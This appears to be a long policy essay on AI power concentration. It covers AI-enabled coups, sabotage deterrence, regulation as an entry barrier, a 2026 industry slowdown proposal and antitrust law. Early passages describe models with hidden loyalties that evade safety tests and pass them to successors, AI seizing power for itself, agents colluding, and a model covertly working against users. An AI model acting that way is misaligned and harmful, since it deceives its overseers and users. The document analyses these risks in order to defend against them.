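- Someone at a developer trains a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model passes its safety tests and acts only later, perhaps after the army has installed it. If models help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people have exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.

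The danger is greater when one project is far ahead of the rest, because nobody else has AI good enough to find a secret loyalty or resist an attack, and the government has little choice of supplier. A secret loyalty in a single supplier's model affects all of an army's AI systems. If the army buys equal shares of its systems from three independent developers, a loyalty in one developer's model affects only a third of them, and the others can resist.

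Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against their models helping anyone seize power, including the developers' own executives. They also want audits for secret loyalties, and they want developers to share their most powerful systems with several independent groups. They recommend that governments oversee the leading projects, limit their own uses of AI, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

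Sharing powerful systems makes exclusive control harder but misuse easier. Project Glasswing was a partial compromise, because it gave Anthropic's competitors and other organisations access to Mythos Preview without releasing it to everyone. The hidden limits on Fable 5 are a less reassuring precedent, because they made a model work against some users in ways those users couldn't see. They were still far milder than a secret loyalty, and Anthropic disclosed the policy.

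According to a comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups*, the plotters would also be in danger, because they would have to trust AI systems to seize power while having few people to control those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves.

### Who could stop a company?

Several groups could stop a company well before it threatened a government. The state controls the police and the courts, and can cut the power to a data centre on its territory. Suppliers have influence too, since Anthropic rents computing capacity from companies that compete with it. Other leading developers can offer customers an alternative and use their own models to look for wrongdoing.

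Staff can be surprisingly powerful. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Employees could presumably use the same power against a leader.

Together these restraints make a seizure of power by any current developer very unlikely, but they could weaken for related reasons. Successful deterrence would remove the rivals, and threats to resign would carry less weight if AI did most of the research. Courts are also slow. The Google search case took almost five years from the first complaint to the ruling on remedies, far longer than AI developers lag behind one another. A government also offers little protection against a coup by its own leader.

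### Sabotage as deterrence

Foreign governments may not wait to find out whether these restraints work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it could succeed. The state might start by secretly interfering with training, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

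The nuclear doctrine relies on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike. If retaliation would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm and the strike has a 50% chance of preventing it, the prize must be worth more than 1,000 units. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth more than 9,000. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser can't retaliate because the winner dominates it completely. The loser also suffers the disaster if the winner loses control of its AI, so the loser gains little safety by holding back.

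Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM can't depend on retaliation and that the sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. They compare such sabotage to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most of the criticism concerns whether a state could time the sabotage correctly.

One problem is deciding what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as the trigger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers will approach this point gradually, that no single step will clearly justify a response, and that little time may remain by the end. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections leave months or years to act. They add that vague threats can work, since nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on US infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

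A state would also have to know how far its rival's AI had advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit, and Wildeford agrees in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that visibility is limited. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

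Even well-timed sabotage might only delay a project. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage, and MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. Recent wars provide some evidence about physical attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Ukrainian drones disabling three Yandex data centres in October 2026, and Iranian drones hitting Amazon's in the Gulf in March. Amazon could not restore data stored only at two of its sites, but most customers resumed work in other regions. Data centres are evidently easy to hit, but it is hard to stop an owner that has many of them. These attacks took place in existing wars, so they are weak evidence of whether a state would start a war over AI.

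Hendrycks and Khoja report a further objection from RAND researchers, that a state has little reason to give up its project because it would lose about as much as if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose a project would be worth 100 if it succeeded and would cost another 10 to finish. The state should continue unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of working. If successful sabotage also came with wider attacks that did 30 in damage to the state, a 70% chance would be enough to deter it. Wider attacks therefore make the threat more effective, but they also make war more likely.

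Better defences could make escalation more likely too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see mutual deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it would slow both sides down. But they warn that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain. As nuclear powers, the United States and China would be reluctant to attack each other over research that looked harmless, but they might take the risk if one side's AI was visibly improving itself very fast. Military strikes have already entered policy debate. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) covers a report by a former national security adviser that calls for the US to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development.

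Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. That defense is partly right, because states would fear a rival's breakthrough even without MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened to attack is under more pressure to do so, even if its information is poor. MIRI would prefer an earlier trigger, such as advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to detect, but limiting them would delay some of AI's benefits.

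### Promising not to abuse a lead

A leading state could try to persuade its rivals that an attack is unnecessary. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They focus on the government even though companies lead in AI, partly because other countries may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

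In their model, a rival must decide whether to attack the leader before the leader gains its advantage. If each side would lose 20 from a war and the rival would lose 100 from being dominated, the rival attacks when it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%.

Spending money to show good intentions doesn't work in this model. A peaceful leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but a leader that valued domination at 100 would pay up to 120, so it could match whatever the peaceful one spent. The leader instead needs a penalty of more than 100 that applies only if it breaks its promise. Damage to its reputation probably isn't enough, since voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary and a dominant state has little to fear from other countries.

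AI makes such promises less credible in two ways. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. The country's intentions may also change, because new people take office or because the prospect of so much power changes the people already there.

Patell and Guest suggest ordinary measures, such as diplomacy and more congressional control over first strikes, and some much more speculative ones:

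| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held abroad | The leader uses them remotely, and the host country seizes or destroys them if the leader breaks its promise | The leader might take them back by force |
| Weapons that can't strike first | Built-in controls unlock them only after an attack | Either side might deceive the controls, and the leader might keep other weapons |
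| Automatic self-punishment | A first strike cuts the power to the leader's own military data centres | A false alarm could disarm the leader |
| AI models that refuse to help with domination | Developers train the models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Developers can't make refusals reliable, and rivals can't easily check them |

The last measure would also have to survive every new generation of AI. A model that refused to help dominate other countries might still help build a successor that would agree. Developers could train each model to build only successors with the same rule, but even a small risk of failure would compound. If the rule had a 95% chance of surviving each generation, it would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. A perfectly reliable method would also be dangerous, because people couldn't correct a badly chosen rule, and plotters could use it to make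 a secret loyalty permanent.

Promises could still help if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the leader would get it. Suppose the rival attacks only if it thinks the combined risk is above 20%. It sees a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would get it, and a 50% chance that the leader would then abuse it. The combined risk is 24.5%, so the rival attacks. If diplomacy and legal limits lowered the chance of abuse to 40%, the combined risk would fall to 19.6%, and the rival would hold back. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the leader would get it, the leader would have to lower the chance of abuse to 20%.

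### One dominant system or many

The best argument for one dominant system is that it could end the competition. Nobody would have to cut corners to keep up, and no state would have to fear a rival's breakthrough. The system could also stop anyone from building an engineered disease or a hostile AI, whereas many independent systems would be only as safe as the least safe one. Competition could be harmful even if every system obeyed its owner, because owners who put power first would tend to gain influence at the expense of those who didn't.

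Those who prefer many systems can accept all of this and still object to relying on one set of goals that nobody could correct. People can compare several systems, leave a bad one and use the others to resist an attempt to seize power. Several systems might collude, as AI agents have done in market tests, but collusion among independent systems with different owners is harder to organise than the abuse of a single system.

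The choice is partly between a large one-time risk and a smaller recurring one. Suppose a dominant system has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, while competing systems have a 2% chance of a catastrophic war in each decade. Competition is safer for about 50 years, after which its cumulative risk exceeds 10%. If the competitors can reduce the risk over time, for instance through inspections or treaties, competition may stay safer indefinitely.

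The case for having several systems is stronger for now, because nobody can reliably check whom an advanced model would obey or what its successors would do. A world with several systems could still choose a single one later, if people learned how to make it trustworthy, but a dominant system might never allow a return to several. The advantage of keeping that choice open would disappear if competing systems were likely to cause a catastrophe before anyone learned how to check them. Even then, an attempt to become dominant could provoke the war that dominance is meant to prevent.

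## Which rules restrain a leader, and which protect it?

Governments can influence whether AI ends up with one dominant developer or several. But a rule written to restrain the leading developers can also protect them from newcomers.

### Regulation as an entry barrier

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that established industries often want regulation because it limits competition. An industry with political influence could ask for subsidies, but new firms would enter to share them. Limits on entry don't have that drawback. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

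A rule that costs every firm about the same amount can keep firms out even if it doesn't limit their number. A testing requirement that costs $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% of revenue at a start-up that brings in $50 million a year.

The leader can gain from such a rule even though it also has to pay to comply. In the earlier example, a newcomer with an entry cost of 25 enters, and the incumbent accommodates it and earns 1,250. The table adds a safety rule that costs 375 to follow.

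| Rule | Incumbent's compliance cost | Newcomer's total cost of entry | Outcome | Incumbent's profit | Price customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | Accommodated | 1,250 | 25 |
| Same rule for everyone | 375 | 400 | Deterred | 2,025 | 40 |
| Small firms exempt | 375 | 25 | Accommodated | 875 | 25 |
| Public testing cuts the cost to 25 | 25 | 50 | Accommodated | 1,225 | 25 |

When the rule applies to everyone, the incumbent earns 775 more than without it, which gives the incumbent a commercial reason to lobby for the rule. If small firms are exempt, the incumbent loses 375 and would prefer no rule. Public testing also lets the newcomer in, but only because it removes nearly all the compliance cost. If compliance still cost more than about 29, the incumbent would keep the newcomer out.

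Regulation can reduce the number of new products that reach a market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the missing apps may have handled personal data badly, so not all of this was necessarily a loss.

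Sincere campaigners and self-interested firms often support the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle called them "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983, after two groups that both favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales. A developer that calls for AI regulation could be either or both, and the details of the rule it asks for are better evidence of its motives than its speeches are.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI already uses a size threshold, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train very large models. A start-up that reaches that revenue can probably afford the paperwork. The bigger weakness is that a small company could use distillation to build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. Public testing could cover that company without bankrupting it.

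Rules with no safety purpose can also raise the cost of entry. *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that strict copyright enforcement would make training data more expensive and could push out developers that can't afford licences. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, a sum few start-ups could have afforded.

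### Access to models before release

The United States has come close to licensing frontier models without passing a law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

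So far this system seems to have restrained the leaders more than it has protected them. Anthropic could not sell its best models for 19 days, while companies further from the frontier could keep selling theirs. A 30-day wait also shortens a leader's lead over any developer that doesn't have to wait. If the lead is 93 days, as it was over the best open-weight model in December, the leader loses about a third of it. The loss is smaller if the follower needs the released model for distillation.

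The effect could be the opposite for an American start-up that reached the frontier. An established developer can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one product has to pay its staff and computing bills without revenue. The start-up would also know less about what officials want. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the government was still withholding details of the framework. Secret criteria favour companies that already deal with officials and make it easier for a government to reward its friends.

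Published criteria, a fixed deadline and free testing would remove much of that advantage with little loss of safety. Officials might still have good reason to keep some test questions secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.

Open-weight models are a harder case. The government could make Anthropic withdraw a model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The safety argument for review before release is therefore strongest for open models, but these models also give newcomers one of their cheapest ways into the market.

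### The proposal to slow down together

In September 2026 the leading developers proposed limiting competition among themselves. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for "industry-wide coordination" to slow the improvement of AI models. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) recounts the responses as a later lawsuit describes them. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the plan's first step. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

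Amodei expected antitrust law to be a problem for safety discussions. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that the government should mediate or at least enable the discussions, and that it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

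Some of the cooperation had started before the essay. In a July statement, senior staff at several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

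According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued in September.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration was hostile to the idea and called it "moat-digging," business slang for building lasting protection against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

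### Safety measure or cartel?

The companies argue that a developer that slows down alone loses business and does little to reduce the danger. The race models support much of this. In Gan's model, for example, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would. If the government won't set a limit, the companies can slow down together only by agreeing to.

Critics reply that the same agreement would save the companies a lot of money. Suppose each of four leaders spends an extra $10 billion a year on research to keep up with the other three. If they all stop, each saves $10 billion a year, none loses customers to the others, and the public gets slower improvement. According to the lawsuit, Amodei's essay said that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would reassure a company worried about safety, but a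 cartel also lets its members compete less without losing business to one another.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one. The scope of the exemption matters. In his essay, Amodei asked for a waiver covering conversations, whereas the exemption Law360 describes would also cover the slowdown itself.

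Ferguson's objection is weaker than it sounds. A company that sincerely wanted the whole industry to slow down might well ask for regulation and, as a fallback, for permission to make an agreement. Both requests would also suit a company that wanted protection from competition, so they don't show which motive a company has.

Whether an agreement to slow AI development would protect the leaders from rivals depends on whom it covers. If the leaders halved their pace and a follower three months behind kept up its own, the follower would catch up in six months, so the agreement would help rivals compete. It would protect the leaders only if something also held back the followers, such as a law that applied the same limits to everyone or tighter controls on chips.

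A leader with sincere safety concerns would want to restrain followers too, since otherwise the most dangerous work would move to them. But it could accept a cap on capability instead of a limit on the speed of development. A speed limit for everyone keeps the leaders in front, while a cap lets followers catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. A company that insisted on a speed limit when a cap would be equally safe would give critics much stronger grounds to say it was protecting its lead.

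### When can competitors agree?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition.

Greater safety doesn't automatically justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

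Two cases against carmakers show that authorities treat slower innovation as a harm even if no price goes up. In 1969 the US government accused the major American manufacturers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both agreements made products worse for the public, whereas an AI slowdown might make the public safer.

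Standards can also keep out a new product. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic. They packed a safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that one of the companies, Allied Tube, was not immune from antitrust liability.

Companies can still cooperate in many ways. US authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government can also limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. The table applies these principles to AI, though no court has yet ruled on most of the examples.

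| What developers agree to do | Likely treatment in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about dangerous flaws | Lawful | Each remains free to compete |
| Develop common safety tests | Usually lawful | Outsiders can use the tests too |
| Release no model that fails a common test | Uncertain | It limits what they sell, but may give customers a product they can trust |
| Slow research to an agreed pace | Probably unlawful without an exemption | It directly limits improvement |
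| Deny chips or data to developers that won't join | Probably unlawful without an exemption | It shuts out competitors |

Competitors may also campaign together for a law, as the Supreme Court established in 1961 in a case about railroads that had lobbied to hold back the trucking industry. As a result, antitrust law does almost nothing to prevent the behaviour Stigler described. Companies can usually ask the government to restrict their rivals, even when a private agreement to restrict them would be illegal.

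In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, which collects the views of a group of antitrust experts on a slowdown in AI development. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether it would challenge a planned agreement. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the developers' incentives made direct regulation the better answer. The sample is small, but a review letter seems a sensible first step, because requesting one would make the companies specify exactly what they wanted to agree on.

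### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after the essay appeared. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow their products' improvement. They want triple damages and an order for the companies to stop. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

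The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Stan notes that it contains no internal documents and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the fact that they went ahead without one as evidence of intent. Reading the request that way seems a little harsh on Amodei, since a company that wants to obey the law has good reason to ask what it allows.

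The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and public approval of an essay may not count as one. Musk's "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Altman's commitment to the first step and the companies' joint work are better evidence of an agreement, depending on what that work involved. If the companies were only developing safety tests, the work was probably lawful.

Harm will also be hard to prove. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so they are overcharged if the price stays the same while improvements slow down. If competition would have made a $20 subscription worth $22, the overcharge would be $2 a month. But the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that no effect on products had yet appeared. A court would have to estimate how good models would have been without the alleged agreement, when they were already improving quickly.

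In early October, Levine reported that all four companies had been served but had not yet responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court had scheduled the first case conference for December 23. The court had not certified a class, which it would have to do before the plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

### Remedies for each method of deterrence

Merger review makes buying a rival less attractive. Suppose a leader would gain 200, after paying the purchase price, from removing a possible competitor, and would lose 60 in fees and delay if an authority blocked the deal. It would go ahead unless it thought the chance of a block was above about 77%. Strict review could therefore stop many purchases, but occasional enforcement would change little. Strict review could also discourage investment in start-ups, because some investors back them in the hope of selling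 them to a larger company. Blocking a merger between frontier developers could also keep a dangerous race going.

Partnerships are harder to police. Bruegel points out that start-ups need the largest technology companies' computing capacity, so an authority that completely separated the two might leave start-ups unable to train competitive models. The authority could instead ban exclusive terms and require companies to give notice of licence-and-hire deals. Customers' lawsuits have so far been a weak substitute for action by authorities. In a case ChatGPT users brought over Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI, a judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send other claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

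Requiring developers to treat API customers equally would address the temptation to give competing applications worse service. Besanson and Celani (2026) propose a set of duties called "Neutral Inference" for developers whose models other businesses depend on. A developer would have to give competing applications the same quality of service as its own, disclose how its assistants choose among services, and offer fair and non-discriminatory terms. For restricted models like Mythos, Besanson adds a fourth duty to be open about access tiers and follow a disciplined path to wider release.

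Under these duties, a developer that slowed down a rival coding assistant would have to slow down its own too, so it would gain nothing. The duties could also discourage useful investment, because an application and a model designed together may work better than any outsider's product. Safety would suffer if "equal treatment" prevented a developer from quickly cutting off a dangerous customer. Besanson estimates benefits of tens of billions of dollars a year but describes these as order-of-magnitude figures. They depend on the same rough calibration as the foreclosure scores.

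Portability rules let customers take their data and settings to another supplier. These rules make an early lead in customers less valuable, so a leader has less reason to sacrifice profit to build one. But the leader may then stop offering low introductory prices, as with the openness trap. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud companies from charging customers to switch. For AI models, a portability rule would have to define what customers can take. Taking a company's own documents is harmless, but millions of saved answers from a strong model could also serve as training data for distillation.

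Public computing capacity would help newcomers directly and give a leader less reason to hoard chips, but scale is an obstacle. In 2024 Bruegel estimated that a single Meta system with 350,000 chips would cost more than $10 billion, and doubted that governments could keep up. The European Union has since planned to mobilise €20 billion for a handful of large AI computing centres, while Anthropic alone has $447.5 billion of commitments due before the end of 2030. Officials would also have to choose who got the chips, and might favour companies with political connections. Public capacity is therefore more useful for academic research, safety testing and specialised models than for creating another frontier developer, which would also add a competitor to the race.

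Disclosure duties are the least burdensome of these remedies. A leader that must reveal its restrictions can't quietly weaken a competitor, and customers can respond before they become dependent. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on Fable 5 a day after disclosing them, which is some evidence that disclosure works. But detailed safety reports can help attackers, and news of a close rival can speed up a race. Publishing prices and capacity plans could also help the leaders coordinate.

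### American, European and British powers

| Jurisdiction | Strongest powers | When they apply | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Court orders, triple damages and undoing mergers | Unlawful agreements, exclusionary conduct by a monopolist, or mergers that threaten competition | No developer is clearly a monopolist |
| European Union | Orders, fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and standing duties for "gatekeepers" | Unlawful agreements, abuse of a dominant position, or designation as a gatekeeper | The gatekeeper law covers listed services, and AI models are not a separate category |
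| United Kingdom | Rules written for a single company, and fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | After the CMA finds that the company has "strategic market status" | Each designation covers a particular activity |

The United States relies most heavily on courts, so its powers work slowly, but private parties have a large role. The subscribers could sue within a week without first persuading a regulator to act. American law also lets a leader charge high prices, even if it has a monopoly, and seldom forces it to sell to a competitor.

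European law applies to a dominant company sooner. The EU's courts usually presume dominance at a market share of 50%. Menlo Ventures' estimate of 55% for Anthropic would exceed that threshold if it also held in Europe and the market consisted only of business spending on model APIs. Even then, Anthropic would break the law only by abusing its position. Bruegel thinks the EU couldn't use competition law to force access to computing hardware as an essential facility, because no company is the only source.

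The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on gatekeepers before anyone proves harm. Its gatekeepers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, so it is better suited to regulating companies that distribute AI than developers that sell models through APIs. The European Commission can also use ordinary competition law against the distributors. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into Meta's plan to bar rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's tools for businesses.

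Britain's system is the most flexible, because the CMA can write rules for a particular company after an investigation. When the CMA gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025, it included AI-generated answers in search results but left out the Gemini assistant. It could revisit that choice as people's habits change. The drawback of this flexibility is that a company can't easily predict which rules it will face.

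### Who should decide on access?

Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading means that somebody must refuse access, but a market stays open only if newcomers can get what they need to compete. This conflict is worst when a developer decides alone, because its interest in profit can lead it to refuse access wrongly or grant it too freely.

Suppose a careful rival wants to use a leader's restricted model. Access would bring the public 10 in benefits and 4 in expected harm, but the leader would earn only 3 in fees and lose 15 in sales. The leader would refuse, although the public would gain. Now suppose a careless customer wants access that would bring 10 in benefits and 30 in expected harm. If the leader would collect 12 in fees and bear only 5 of the harm, it would accept, although the public would lose. A body with no stake in the leader's profits could correct both mistakes.

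The body's independence would be hard to protect. An industry-run organisation could end up like the safety association in the Allied Tube case, and a government agency could favour companies with friends in office. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make either kind of abuse easier to detect. The criteria should concern an applicant's safeguards, not whether it competes with the leader. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why Fable 5's limit covered developers whose safeguards were as strong as its own.

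Rules that protect competitors also need to work quickly. In the Google search case, a technical committee had still not worked out the terms for sharing data eight months after the ruling on remedies, which is longer than many AI models stay at the frontier. A developer could keep the power to suspend a customer immediately, but access would return after, say, two weeks unless a review body approved a longer suspension. That would protect the public in an emergency without letting a leader hold up a competitor for months.

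Restrictions could also expire once people can download a model with the same dangerous ability, because the restrictions then protect the leader's profits more than the public. An access body can give people time to prepare for such a model, but it can't stop a foreign developer from releasing one. Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. That is enough time to fix many software flaws, but new vaccines and other defences against biological weapons usually take longer, so access rules would have to be combined with controls on laboratories and dangerous materials.
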